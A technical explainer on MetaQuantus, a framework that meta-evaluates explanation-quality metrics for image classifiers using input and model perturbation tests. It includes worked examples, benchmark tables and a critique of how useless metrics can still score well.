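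Hedström and colleagues followed earlier work by Kirill Bykov and colleagues in using multiplicative noise to maintain the variance of the network. The minor noise roughly does this, but the disruptive noise does not. It multiplies each weight by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, which raises the mean square of the weights to five times its original value (1² + 2²), so the disrupted network's weights are larger as well as different.

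### What changes and what stays fixed

After each draw of noise, the explanation method runs again, and the metric scores the new explanation. In the model test, the original and perturbed scores are

$$\hat{q} = \Psi(\Phi, x, f_{\theta}, \hat{y}), \qquad q' = \Psi(\Phi, x, f_{\hat{\theta}}, \hat{y})$$

where Ψ is the metric, Φ the explanation method and f the network. The weights are the only difference between the two. In particular, the metric does not compare the old explanation with the new network. It removes features from the disrupted network in the order, or with the weighting, that the disrupted network's own explanation gives.

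The class being explained also stays the same, so that both scores concern the same output. If the network predicted "cat" before the disruption and "dog" after it, the new heatmap still explains the "cat" output.

This has a side effect on metrics whose scores depend on the size of the output, such as pixel-flipping. In the linear example, doubling the weights from (3, 2, 1) to (6, 4, 2) doubles the area under the curve from 3.33 to 6.67. A larger area counts as a worse score, even though the removal order is still the best possible. If the output is a probability, the score tends to improve instead, because disruption usually lowers the probability of the original class, so the curve starts lower and its area shrinks. Doubling the weights doesn't change Faithfulness Correlation, because a correlation doesn't depend on scale.

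The settings of the explanation method and the metric stay the same throughout. For both faithfulness metrics, Hedström and colleagues drew the fill values at random from the range of the test data, so part of any difference between two scores comes from the metric's randomness. They also divided each explanation by the square root of its mean squared attribution, which turns (3, 6, 1) into (0.77, 1.53, 0.26). This puts the explanation methods on a common scale without changing either faithfulness score, because it preserves the order and proportions of the attributions.

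The full procedure for one metric is then as follows:

1. Record the predicted class for each of N inputs, explain it with each of L explanation methods, and score the explanations.
2. Draw minor noise for the input and check that the predicted classes stay the same.
3. Explain the originally predicted classes again and score the new explanations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K sets of perturbed scores.
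5. Do the same with disruptive input noise, checking that the predicted classes change, and then with both kinds of noise on the weights.
6. Compute the four consistency scores separately for the input test and the model test.

For their main ImageNet results, Hedström and colleagues used 206 photographs, three explanation methods and K = 5, and ran everything three times to get a mean and a standard deviation. If both tests reuse the original scores, each run needs 206 × 3 × 21 = 12,978 explanations and the same number of scores for each metric.

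### The four consistency scores

Intra-consistency (IAC) compares a metric's scores before and after the perturbation, for one explanation method at a time. Let q̂ be the list of original scores for the N inputs and q′ₖ the list after the k-th draw of noise. Then

$$\mathrm{IAC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(\hat{q}, q'_k)$$

where d is the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the change in score for each input, ranks the changes by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks of the rises and the ranks of the falls separately. The p-value is the probability of totals at least as unequal as these if each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall.

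Hedström and colleagues chose this test because metrics use different scales, and their values often mean little on their own. They read a high p-value as a sign that the two sets of scores are similar. A resilient metric should produce similar scores, so IAC for noise resilience is the average p-value. For adversary reactivity, IAC is 1 minus the average p-value, so that higher is better in both cases.

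Inter-consistency (IEC) uses all the explanation methods together. First, average the scores over the K draws, which gives one original and one perturbed score for each input i and method j. Then fill a table U with ones and zeros and take its mean:

$$\mathrm{IEC} = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{i,\,j} U_{ij}$$

For a minor perturbation, an entry is 1 if the method keeps its rank among the methods on that input:

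$$U^{M}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r^{M}_{ij} = r_{ij} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Three methods with scores of 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66, for example, have ranks 2, 1 and 3. For a disruptive perturbation, an entry is 1 if the disrupted score is lower than the original score of the same method on the same input:

$$U^{D}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Q^{D}_{ij} < Q_{ij} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

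A tie counts as 0. When lower scores are better, as with pixel-flipping, the inequality reverses and the disrupted score has to be higher. Nothing else changes, because the agreement between two rankings and the two-sided p-value don't depend on which direction is better.

Meta-consistency (MC) is the plain mean of the four results:

$$\mathrm{MC} = \frac{\mathrm{IAC}_{NR} + \mathrm{IAC}_{AR} + \mathrm{IEC}_{NR} + \mathrm{IEC}_{AR}}{4}$$

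NR stands for noise resilience and AR for adversary reactivity. IAC for reactivity is already reversed. Hedström and colleagues report MC for each test and the average of the two.

With a plain mean, a high score on one requirement can make up for a low score on the other. *SIFT* (2026) sets a similar pair of requirements for detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. A detector's verdict should stay the same when a change to the text preserves faithfulness, and move in the right direction when it doesn't. *SIFT* combines the two results with a harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance more. With scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the plain mean is 0.60 and the harmonic mean is 0.45. *SIFT* also requires an independent check that each change meant to alter faithfulness does flip the faithfulness label, whereas MetaQuantus checks only that the prediction has changed.

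### A worked example

Suppose a metric scores two explanation methods, A and B, on four inputs, and higher scores are better. The scores here are invented, and minor and disruptive noise are each drawn only once (K = 1) to keep the arithmetic short.

| Input | A, original | A, minor | A, disrupted | B, original | B, minor | B, disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
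| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

For method A, minor noise changes the scores by +0.01, −0.02, +0.03 and −0.04, which rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 by size. The ranks of the rises add up to 1 + 3 = 4, and those of the falls to 2 + 4 = 6. Each change could be a rise or a fall, giving 2⁴ = 16 combinations, all equally likely if the noise has no systematic effect. The ranks of the rises total 4 or less in 7 of these combinations, and those of the falls do in another 7, so the p-value is 14/16 = 0.875.

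For method B the changes are +0.01, +0.04, +0.03 and −0.02. The only fall has rank 2. The ranks of the falls total 2 or less in three of the 16 patterns, and the ranks of the rises do so in another three, so the p-value is 6/16 = 0.375. Averaging the two methods' p-values gives an IAC of 0.625 for noise resilience.

After the disruption, all four of A's scores fall, so the ranks of the rises total 0. This happens in one of the 16 possible patterns of rises and falls, and the opposite pattern is just as extreme, so the p-value is 2/16 = 0.125. For B, three scores fall and the smallest change is a rise, so the ranks of the rises total 1 and the p-value is 4/16 = 0.25. The two p-values average 0.1875, so the reversed IAC for reactivity is 1 − 0.1875 = 0.8125.

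Next come the ranks under minor noise. A beats B on inputs 1 and 3 both before and after the noise, and B beats A on input 4 both times. On input 2, A was ahead by 0.50 to 0.45 but is now behind by 0.48 to 0.49. Both methods have changed rank there, so six of the eight entries are 1 and IEC for resilience is 0.75. Under disruption, seven of the eight scores are lower than the originals, the exception being B on input 3, so IEC for reactivity is 0.875. The overall result is

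$$\mathrm{MC} = \frac{0.625 + 0.8125 + 0.75 + 0.875}{4} \approx 0.77$$

With four inputs, the p-value is 0.125 even when every score falls, so no metric can score above 0.875 on IAC for reactivity or above 0.97 on MC. The IAC limit rises to 0.969 with six inputs and 0.998 with ten. The limit doesn't matter in the published experiments, which used at least 206 images per dataset and processed ImageNet images in batches of 50.

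Larger samples cause a different problem, because the p-value depends on how consistent the changes are and not directly on their size. If minor noise had raised A's four scores by only 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, the p-value would have been 0.125 instead of 0.875. If the scores for 50 inputs all moved slightly in one direction, the p-value would be practically zero, and the metric would appear to have no resilience even though the shifts were negligible. Similarly, a tiny but uniform response would give a metric a nearly perfect reactivity score.

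IAC also doesn't measure whether scores rise or fall. If all of A's scores had risen after the disruption, the p-value would still have been 0.125, and only IEC would have shown that they moved the wrong way.

With repeated draws, IAC computes a p-value for each draw and then averages the p-values, while IEC averages the scores before comparing them. Suppose a second draw of minor noise had left the scores on input 2 at 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B. The averages over both draws would be 0.49 and 0.47, so A would again rank above B, and IEC for resilience would rise from 0.75 to 1 if the other ranks held. Averaging the scores can therefore hide changes of rank that a practitioner would see when running the metric once.

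### Why the scores should fall but the ranks may stay

The test compares each explanation method's score under disruption with that method's own original score. Hedström and colleagues chose not to require that disruption change the ranking of the methods, although that would be the opposite of what resilience demands. Disruption could lower every score by 0.3, for instance, which would leave the ranking unchanged even though the metric had reacted strongly. Nobody can rule out such an equal response, because nobody can verify how explanation methods should behave on a disrupted model. In the worked example, A and B keep their order on inputs 1, 2 and 4 even though both scores fall.

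They expect the score to fall because of how an ideal metric, one that measures an explanation method's true quality, would behave. If that true quality varies only slightly, it is close to an upper limit on the scores the method can get, so the ideal metric's original score will be near that limit. A disrupted score should differ from the original, and since there is hardly any room above, it has to be lower.

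The argument assumes that the disrupted score must differ, which is questionable if the new explanation is just as faithful to the disrupted model. Hedström and colleagues make the more limited concession that real scores vary more than the ideal case allows, so the inequality may not always hold. They don't expect IEC for reactivity to come close to 1 in practice. They also note that the claim would need a separate proof for each metric and call for more research on this criterion.

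### Software and limits

The procedure is available as a free Python package, *MetaQuantus*. According to its page on PyPI, the Python package index, it includes plotting code, tutorials and both perturbation tests. It needs PyTorch, a framework for neural networks, and Quantus, a library of metrics for explanations. Users can choose any metric in Quantus and any explanation method that Quantus provides through Captum, PyTorch's explanation library. For each metric they also set a "score direction", as Hedström does in her tutorial, to specify whether higher or lower scores are better.

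PyPI describes the *metaquantus* package as under active development, but its page in Ecosyste.ms' index of research software lists the last code change as almost two years old. The page also lists four releases and one contributor.

The user chooses how many explanation methods to include. Hedström and colleagues tried different sets of two, three and four methods on three small image datasets and concluded that the choice had limited influence on MC. The number of methods does affect what IEC for resilience can detect, because two methods can be ranked in only two orders and a score can change a lot without changing the ranking.

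All of Hedström and colleagues' experiments involve image classification. They plan to extend the work to tables, text and time series, which will require metrics that support those kinds of data. The ready-made experiments cover only ImageNet and three datasets of small pictures of digits or clothing. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) later used the procedure to test a modified way of scoring explanations on ImageNet photographs and pictures of clothing. Hedström and colleagues also leave open the effects of perturbing the input and the model at the same time, or of perturbing the network's internal representations.

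## What scores a useless metric gets

Hedström and colleagues report an average MC of 0.48 for Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet. MC ranges from 0 to 1, and a metric that returned random numbers would also score about 0.48. Useless metrics rarely score 0, and some score quite high.

### Two metrics built to fail

Hedström and colleagues checked MetaQuantus by running it on two metrics that ignore the model, the input and the explanation. The constant metric draws one set of scores between 0 and 1 and returns the same set after every perturbation, so it should fail on reactivity. The shifted metric draws new random scores each time, with a mean between −100,000 and −1 before a perturbation and between 0 and 1 after it. It should fail on resilience because even a minor perturbation shifts the mean.

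Both metrics scored almost exactly as expected over five runs. The MC column is the mean of the other four.

| Metric | IAC, resilience | IAC, reactivity | IEC, resilience | IEC, reactivity | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, both tests | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Shifted, input test | 0.015 | 0.983 | 0.248 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Shifted, model test | 0.014 | 0.973 | 0.248 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

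The constant metric scores 1 for resilience and 0 for reactivity, so its plain mean is 0.5. A harmonic mean of the two scores, like the one in *SIFT*, would be 0.

The shifted metric has no information about the model, yet it looks almost perfectly reactive by IAC, so a change in the scores proves nothing by itself. With four explanation methods, a random ranking puts each method back in its old place a quarter of the time, so the metric's rank agreement of 0.248 isn't a sign of partial success either.

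IEC for reactivity detects the shifted metric only because the perturbed scores are higher than the originals and the test counts scores that fall. If the two ranges for the mean had been swapped, every disrupted score would have been lower, and the expected MC would have been (0 + 1 + 0.25 + 1)/4 = 0.56. A metric that ignores everything would then have scored higher than the constant one, and only its poor resilience would have revealed the problem. The MC can hide this failure, so readers need the four separate scores.

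### Pure noise as a reference

Few real metrics would fail in either of these ways. A more natural kind of useless metric draws a new random number from the same distribution each time, whether or not anything has been perturbed. The scores below are calculated from the formulas in the previous section, rather than taken from a published result, and assume a symmetric distribution such as the normal.

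- **IAC:** the original and perturbed scores differ only by chance, so the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It averages 0.5 for resilience, and reversing it for reactivity gives 0.5 again.
- **IEC for resilience:** each of the L explanation methods keeps its rank with probability 1/L.
- **IEC for reactivity:** the disrupted score is worse than the original half the time.

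The average is then

$$\mathrm{MC} = \frac{1}{4}\left(0.5 + 0.5 + \frac{1}{L} + 0.5\right)$$

which is 0.50 for two explanation methods, 0.46 for three, 0.44 for four and 0.42 for six. The ImageNet benchmark used three methods and the benchmarks on small pictures used six. A rank agreement of 0.33 is therefore pure chance on ImageNet but twice the chance level on the small pictures.

A very good metric would also get an IAC of roughly 0.5 for resilience. Suppose minor noise moves each score by about a thousandth, up as often as down. Because the Wilcoxon test ignores the absolute size of the changes, the p-value averages 0.5 here too. The average gets close to 1 only if many of the scores stay exactly the same, as they do for the constant metric and might for a metric that can only return 0 or 1. A metric with tiny, balanced fluctuations and perfect results on the other three scores would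 have an MC of 0.875.

A useless metric can also reach that figure. For example, a metric could ignore the explanation and return the network's probability for the class it originally predicted. Minor noise barely changes this probability in either direction. All the explanation methods get the same score, so their ranks never change. When a disruption changes the predicted label, the probability of the original class nearly always falls. The metric's MC is about 0.875, even though it gives faithful and random explanations the same score. MetaQuantus detects metrics that respond to nothing, but it can pass a metric that responds only to the model.

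### How the number of inputs changes the result

The p-value in IAC also depends on how many inputs there are. Let m be the average change in a metric's score, divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes are normally distributed and the number of inputs N is large, the expected p-value is approximately

$$E[p] \approx 2F(a)\,\bigl(1 - F(a)\bigr), \qquad a = m\sqrt{\frac{3N}{2\pi}}$$

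where F(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. With no systematic shift, m is 0 and the expected p-value is 0.5 for any N. With a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, it falls steadily as N grows:

| Number of inputs | IAC if the noise is minor | IAC if the noise is disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 206 (ImageNet) | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 384 (digits on photographic backgrounds) | 0.16 | 0.84 |
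| 1,024 (MNIST digits, or clothing) | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The named rows use the sample sizes that Hedström and colleagues give for their datasets. The same small shift looks like a weak reaction on 50 inputs and a nearly perfect one on 1,024. The shift also makes a metric look far less resilient on the larger sample. If it is equally large under minor and disruptive noise, the two effects cancel in the MC, which is another reason to look at the separate scores.

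The effective sample on ImageNet may be smaller than 206, because the command MetaQuantus supplies for repeating the benchmark covers one slice of 50 images. This would affect comparisons between datasets. In the model test, Faithfulness Correlation has an IAC for reactivity of 0.59 on ImageNet and 0.89 on MNIST, although the share of scores that fell is similar, at 0.55 and 0.59. Sample size alone could produce a gap in IAC like this, though the networks and images also differ.

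The same problem arises when researchers use the Wilcoxon test to compare explanation methods. A smaller p-value doesn't have to mean a larger difference between methods. In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025), the XRAI method beat a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients with an effect size of 0.044 and a p-value of about 10⁻³⁸. It beat GradCAM by more, with an effect size of 0.063, but the p-value was larger, at 10⁻²⁶.

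*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) tests whether each explanation method scores significantly better than a random map and, if so, also reports the median difference. Most metrics have no meaningful unit, so these differences are informative only relative to each other. A reaction test could similarly report the median change under disruptive noise divided by the typical size of the changes under minor noise. This ratio has no unit and doesn't grow just because the test uses more images.

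### Changing the explanation methods and the metric's settings

When Hedström and colleagues varied the set of explanation methods, the error bars across the sets generally didn't overlap for two metrics of the same type, so changing the set is unlikely to change which metric scores higher. It can still change the MC itself. The noise metric's score drops from 0.50 with two methods to 0.44 with four.

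They also used the MC to tune Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet. They tried twelve settings, combining three fill values (black, the mean, and random values from a uniform distribution) with four subset sizes (28, 52, 102 and 128 features). They ran each setting three times, with three draws of noise per run. They recommend the mean with 102 features, which had the highest MC. They observe that the settings differed little, whereas earlier studies had found that such choices strongly affect the results of faithfulness metrics.

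The recommendation is weaker than it sounds, because even if all twelve settings were equally good, the highest-scoring one would beat the average by about 1.6 standard errors by chance. In the ImageNet benchmark, the MC of Faithfulness Correlation had a standard deviation of about 0.08. If the tuning runs varied as much, the standard error over three runs would be about 0.05, and the chance lead over the average would be roughly 0.08.

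The similarity between the settings doesn't contradict the earlier studies either. MetaQuantus compares each setting only with itself, before and after a perturbation. Two settings could rank the explanation methods in opposite orders and still get the same MC. A metric that returned pure noise would also get the same score in all twelve settings, and Faithfulness Correlation's benchmark score on ImageNet is close to what such a metric would get.

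### Random explanations as a control

Another check keeps the metric and the network unchanged but uses an explanation known to be worthless. Quantus' *User guidelines* advise including a random explanation as a control, to confirm that a metric behaves well in the user's own setting. This would catch the metric that returns the network's probability, because a random heatmap would score the same as any other.

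In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ran this control on 14 metrics, six of them for faithfulness. They compared nine real explanation methods with three dummies: a map of random values, an edge detector, and a fixed blob in the centre of the image. They used two networks on 2,000 ImageNet images and one on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummies poorly. Pixel-flipping and a version of it that removes whole patches ranked the random map well on ResNet-50. A third metric, which checks whether the output rises as features are added in order of importance, ranked the central blob first on one dataset and last on another.

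The result for the random map is the most damaging, because there is no reason to expect a random map to be right. A central blob can be partly right by accident, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and edges often do matter to a network. Stassin and colleagues don't say why the random map did well, but they remark that maps with scattered, fine-grained pixels usually beat other maps on faithfulness metrics. Blacking out pixels all over a photograph may confuse a network whether or not those pixels were important.

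A dummy explanation should sometimes score well, however. The central blob never changes, so a metric that rewards stability under small changes to the input should give it the best possible score, and two of the three stability metrics ranked it accordingly. The parameter randomisation test gave the random map a good rank, as the test's bias towards noisy explanations would suggest. Anyone using a control therefore has to work out beforehand how the metric should score it.

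A random explanation often scores far from zero, as with the 0.5 on the mosaics that Arias-Duart and colleagues use. In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling* (2024), all the explanation methods scored between 0.5 and 0.6 when the model received random data, which puts the level for a useless result at about 0.55. Sometimes researchers can also check how a correct explanation scores. *CoSy* (2024) scores written descriptions of what individual neurons respond to. For 50 output neurons, the correct description is known because it is the name of the class. These descriptions scored consistently high, while random ones scored low.

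A single random explanation is an unreliable reference. In the linear example from the first section, a random removal order gives an average pixel-flipping score of 5.00, but one order in six is the best possible and scores 3.33. Eiras-Franco and colleagues measured the effect on a small dataset with ten features, where they could score all 3,628,800 possible orders. They subtracted a reference score from each explanation's score and checked how well this preserved the ranking. Their own reference is the "inverse" explanation, which keeps the same attribution values but reverses the features' ranking, so (3, 6, 1) becomes (3, 1, 6). With it, 85% of pairs kept their order. Matching that with random references took more than six draws per explanation.

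They then ran both versions through MetaQuantus with three explanation methods. On pictures of clothing, pixel-flipping had an MC of 0.58 with one random reference and 0.80 with the inverse. Climate researchers have a convenient way to express such results, and *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) applies it to explanations. A skill score measures how far a result improves on an uninformative reference, usually as

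$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{reference}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{reference}}$$

The two versions of pixel-flipping have skills of 0.22 and 0.63 when the noise metric's 0.46 is the reference and 1 is the perfect score. The first version is much closer to noise than a reader would think from its MC of 0.58.

The reference has to come from the same network as the score it is compared with. Eiras-Franco and colleagues found that the pixel-flipping scores of all possible orders had a standard deviation of 0.191 on a trained network and 0.001 on an untrained one. A random explanation therefore scores almost the same as the best one on the untrained network, so a control run on that network can't show whether the metric works.

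## What real metrics react to: input noise or model randomness

Hedström and colleagues ran both perturbation tests on ten widely used metrics, two from each of five categories. Pixel-flipping and Faithfulness Correlation represent faithfulness. The other eight measure different qualities of an explanation:

- Localisation metrics use a mask that marks where the object is. Pointing-Game returns 1 if the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the mask and 0 otherwise. Relevance Mass Accuracy returns the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask.
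- Robustness metrics measure how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Max-Sensitivity and Local Lipschitz Estimate both take the largest change over ten altered copies of the input.
- Randomisation metrics compare two explanations that ought to differ. The parameter randomisation test compares the explanations of the given network and a randomised one, and Random Logit compares the explanations of two classes.
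- Complexity metrics measure how concise the explanation is. Sparseness uses the Gini index, a measure of inequality, and a metric simply called Complexity uses entropy.

The benchmark used a pretrained ResNet-18 for ImageNet, small LeNets for the MNIST digits and the pictures of clothing (98% and 87% accurate, respectively), and a ResNet-9 for digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds. On ImageNet, it tested three explanation methods: Saliency, Gradient × Input and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at randomly sampled points. On the other three datasets, it tested Gradient, Saliency, GradCAM, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes.

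The table gives the reactivity scores of five metrics. The first number in each cell is IAC, which is close to 1 if the metric's scores change consistently in either direction. The second is IEC, the share of those scores that got worse. A metric that returned fresh random numbers would get about 0.5 for both.

| Metric | Test | ImageNet | Digits | Clothing | Digits on photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
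| Pixel-flipping | Input | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.70 |
| Pixel-flipping | Model | 0.69 / 0.57 | 0.96 / 0.63 | 0.96 / 0.56 | 0.97 / 0.53 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Input | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.59 | 0.99 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.63 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Model | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.90 / 0.58 | 0.86 / 0.52 | 0.94 / 0.62 |
| Pointing-Game | Input | 0.10 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
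| Pointing-Game | Model | 0.58 / 0.20 | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.53 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Input | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.31 / 0.22 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Model | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.79 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 0.79 |
| Max-Sensitivity | Input | 1.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.08 |
| Max-Sensitivity | Model | 0.59 / 0.45 | 0.94 / 0.73 | 0.96 / 0.50 | 0.97 / 0.61 |

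One cell differs from the published version. The published MC equals the mean of its four parts in 79 of 80 cases across ten metrics, two tests and four datasets. The exception is Relevance Mass Accuracy in the model test on digits with photographic backgrounds, where the published MC is 0.856 but the parts average 0.725. Four of the numbers in that row seem to be in the wrong columns. If the MC is 0.751 and the parts are 0.358, 1.000, 0.856 and 0.791, both the MC and the average over the two tests are correct. The IAC for reactivity is then 1.00 instead of 0.358.

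The published average MC of pixel-flipping on clothing contains a second error. It is given as 0.530, the same as for Faithfulness Correlation, but the two tests gave 0.573 and 0.649, which average 0.611.

### Telling the two tests apart

The published tables have two rows for each metric, and only the shading shows which row is the input test and which is the model test. Swapping them would reverse several of the findings, so it is worth checking which is which against the numbers. Hedström and colleagues remark that localisation metrics hardly react in the input test, and these metrics react less in the second row, which is evidence that the second row is the input test.

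The stronger evidence comes from the two robustness metrics. Write e(x) for the explanation of input x, and δ for a small change to the input. The metrics are then

$$\mathrm{MS} = \max_{\delta} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x+\delta) \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{LLE} = \max_{\delta} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x+\delta) \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

Both divide the change in the explanation by a length, but Max-Sensitivity (MS) uses the length of the input and Local Lipschitz Estimate (LLE) the length of the small change. In the model test the input stays the same, so the denominator of Max-Sensitivity can't change. The two metrics should then get worse about equally often, as they do in the first row:

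| Share of scores that got worse | ImageNet | Digits | Clothing | Digits on photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row, Max-Sensitivity | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| First row, Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Second row, Max-Sensitivity | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Second row, Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The large gap in the second row makes sense only if the input changed. The Faithfulness Correlation scores of 0.59 and 0.89 in the previous section therefore come from the input test, not the model test. The model test gave 0.55 and 0.90, so the point about sample size still holds.

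The denominator also explains why Max-Sensitivity changes in the wrong direction. Disruptive input noise ranges from 0 to 1, so adding it makes the input vector longer. In a picture where 80% of the pixels are black (0) and 20% are white (1), the mean squared pixel value is 0.20 before the noise and 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 7/3 = 0.73 afterwards, which makes the vector 1.9 times as long. The score therefore falls unless the explanation becomes almost twice as unstable. Lower is better for this metric, so nearly all of its scores improve when they should get worse.

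Max-Sensitivity gets an MC of 0.60 in the input test on ImageNet, although only 2% of its scores got worse. Its IAC of 1.00 offsets most of this failure. Judged by MC alone, it ranks slightly above Local Lipschitz Estimate, which has an MC of 0.59 but reacts in the right direction about half the time.

### Pixel-flipping and Faithfulness Correlation

Pixel-flipping reacts more to input noise than to model randomness on all four datasets. On ImageNet, 86% of its scores got worse (a larger area under the output curve) after disruptive input noise, compared with 57% after disruptive model noise. The gap on the other three datasets is 17 to 26 percentage points. These results don't show whether a disrupted model should produce a larger area.

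Nobody matched the strength of the input noise to that of the model randomisation, so pixel-flipping's larger reaction to the noise doesn't establish that it is more sensitive to the input than to the model. The published tables don't give the share of predictions that either disruption changed. If the noise changed more predictions, a good metric should react more strongly to it.

The model test also uses fewer independent cases. Each photograph gets its own input noise, but all photographs in a draw of model noise share one disrupted network. Three runs of five draws therefore cover only fifteen disrupted networks, however many photographs are tested. On ImageNet, the standard deviation of pixel-flipping's IAC for reactivity is 0.405 in the model test and 0.000 in the input test.

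Faithfulness Correlation does much worse on ImageNet. Its scores are almost the same as those of a metric that returns fresh random numbers:

| | IAC, resilience | IAC, reactivity | IEC, resilience | IEC, reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise, three explanation methods | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, model test | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet, input test | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
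| Fresh noise, six explanation methods | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Digits, model test | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Digits, input test | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

Seven of the eight ImageNet scores are within one reported standard deviation of the noise level, and the eighth, 0.55 in the last column, is just outside. The benchmark therefore provides no good evidence that Faithfulness Correlation measured anything on ImageNet. A weak reaction could be lost in the noise, so the metric may still be useful there, but a practitioner could not rely on a single run of it.

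Hedström and colleagues connect the unstable rankings to earlier findings that faithfulness metrics are sensitive to their settings, such as the fill value. But the settings didn't change during the test, so the metric's own randomness is a more direct explanation. Faithfulness Correlation drew new pixel subsets and fill values for every score. If this variation is larger than the differences between explanation methods, their order will be close to random even when the added noise is too slight to matter. Pixel-flipping also used random fill values, but the explanation methods it ranked kept their ranks 71% of the time in one test and 72% in the other, compared with 33% by chance.

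Two results improve on digits. IAC for reactivity rises to about 0.9, and nearly 60% of the scores get worse. But the explanation methods still keep their ranks only 19% of the time, when chance would give 17%. Much of the rise in IAC may come from the larger sample. By the previous section's formula, an average shift of only 0.07 standard deviations gives an IAC of about 0.90 with 1,024 digits, but 0.64 with 206 photographs and 0.54 with 50.

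On clothing, IAC reaches 0.99 in the input test even though only half of the scores got worse. This can happen if the metric reacts consistently, but its scores rise for some explanation methods and fall for others.

### Why localisation metrics hardly react

Pointing-Game is the least reactive of the ten metrics. In the input test on digits and clothing, its resilience and reactivity scores exactly match those of the constant metric from the previous section. Hedström and colleagues had expected localisation metrics to do well, because disrupting the input usually scatters the attributions.

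Hedström and colleagues blame the masks for the localisation metrics' weak reaction. If an object takes up much of the picture, an explanation can get a high localisation score whatever its quality. The benchmark's masks are rectangular boxes around the object. They cover about 35% of the picture for digits and clothing, and up to 64% in some cases. For digits on photographic backgrounds they cover 25%, and the researchers point out that the localisation metrics reacted more on that dataset.

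Large masks can't explain a reaction of zero, although they make these metrics less informative. If the noise scattered the attributions at random, the highest one would land in a box covering 35% of the input 35% of the time. IEC averages the scores over five draws, so an explanation that originally hit the box counts as worse if it misses in even one of them. The probability of five hits is 0.35⁵, or 0.5%. For a box covering 64%, it is 11%. Nearly every explanation that started with a hit should therefore have got worse.

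The comparison between datasets is also weaker support than it seems. With photographic backgrounds, the share of Pointing-Game scores that got worse rose from 11% to 53% in the model test, but only from 0% to 0.1% in the input test, where the problem is. The datasets also differ in background as well as box size. Plain digits have a black background, where Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives zero. If any pixel has a positive attribution, the pixel with the highest attribution must therefore be on the digit, and so inside the box, even for a random network. A photographic background removes this restriction.

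Sparseness allows a more direct check, because it uses the explanation but no mask. If the masks were the main problem, Sparseness should react much more than Relevance Mass Accuracy. In the input test, their scores are very similar:

| IAC / IEC for reactivity | ImageNet | Digits | Clothing | Digits on photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.31 / 0.33 |
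| Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.31 / 0.22 |

Both metrics are computed from the explanation alone. Pixel-flipping, which also runs the network on altered versions of the noisy picture, reacted strongly in the same test. This suggests that the explanations changed very little.

On digits and clothing, the scores look as though most of the explanations did not change at all. If five of the six explanation methods returned exactly the same heatmap before and after the noise, their p-values would be 1. The sixth, GradientSHAP, returns a slightly different heatmap each time because it samples randomly, so its p-value would average 0.5. IAC for resilience would then be 5.5/6 = 0.92, and both reactivity scores would be 0.5/6 = 0.08. The actual scores of Sparseness are 0.93, 0.05 and 0.08 on digits, and 0.92, 0.07 and 0.08 on clothing.

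The entropy-based Complexity metric fits this account less well, because its scores did change consistently. But its average p-value was 0.167 on both datasets, whether the noise was minor or disruptive, as if the strength of the noise made no difference.

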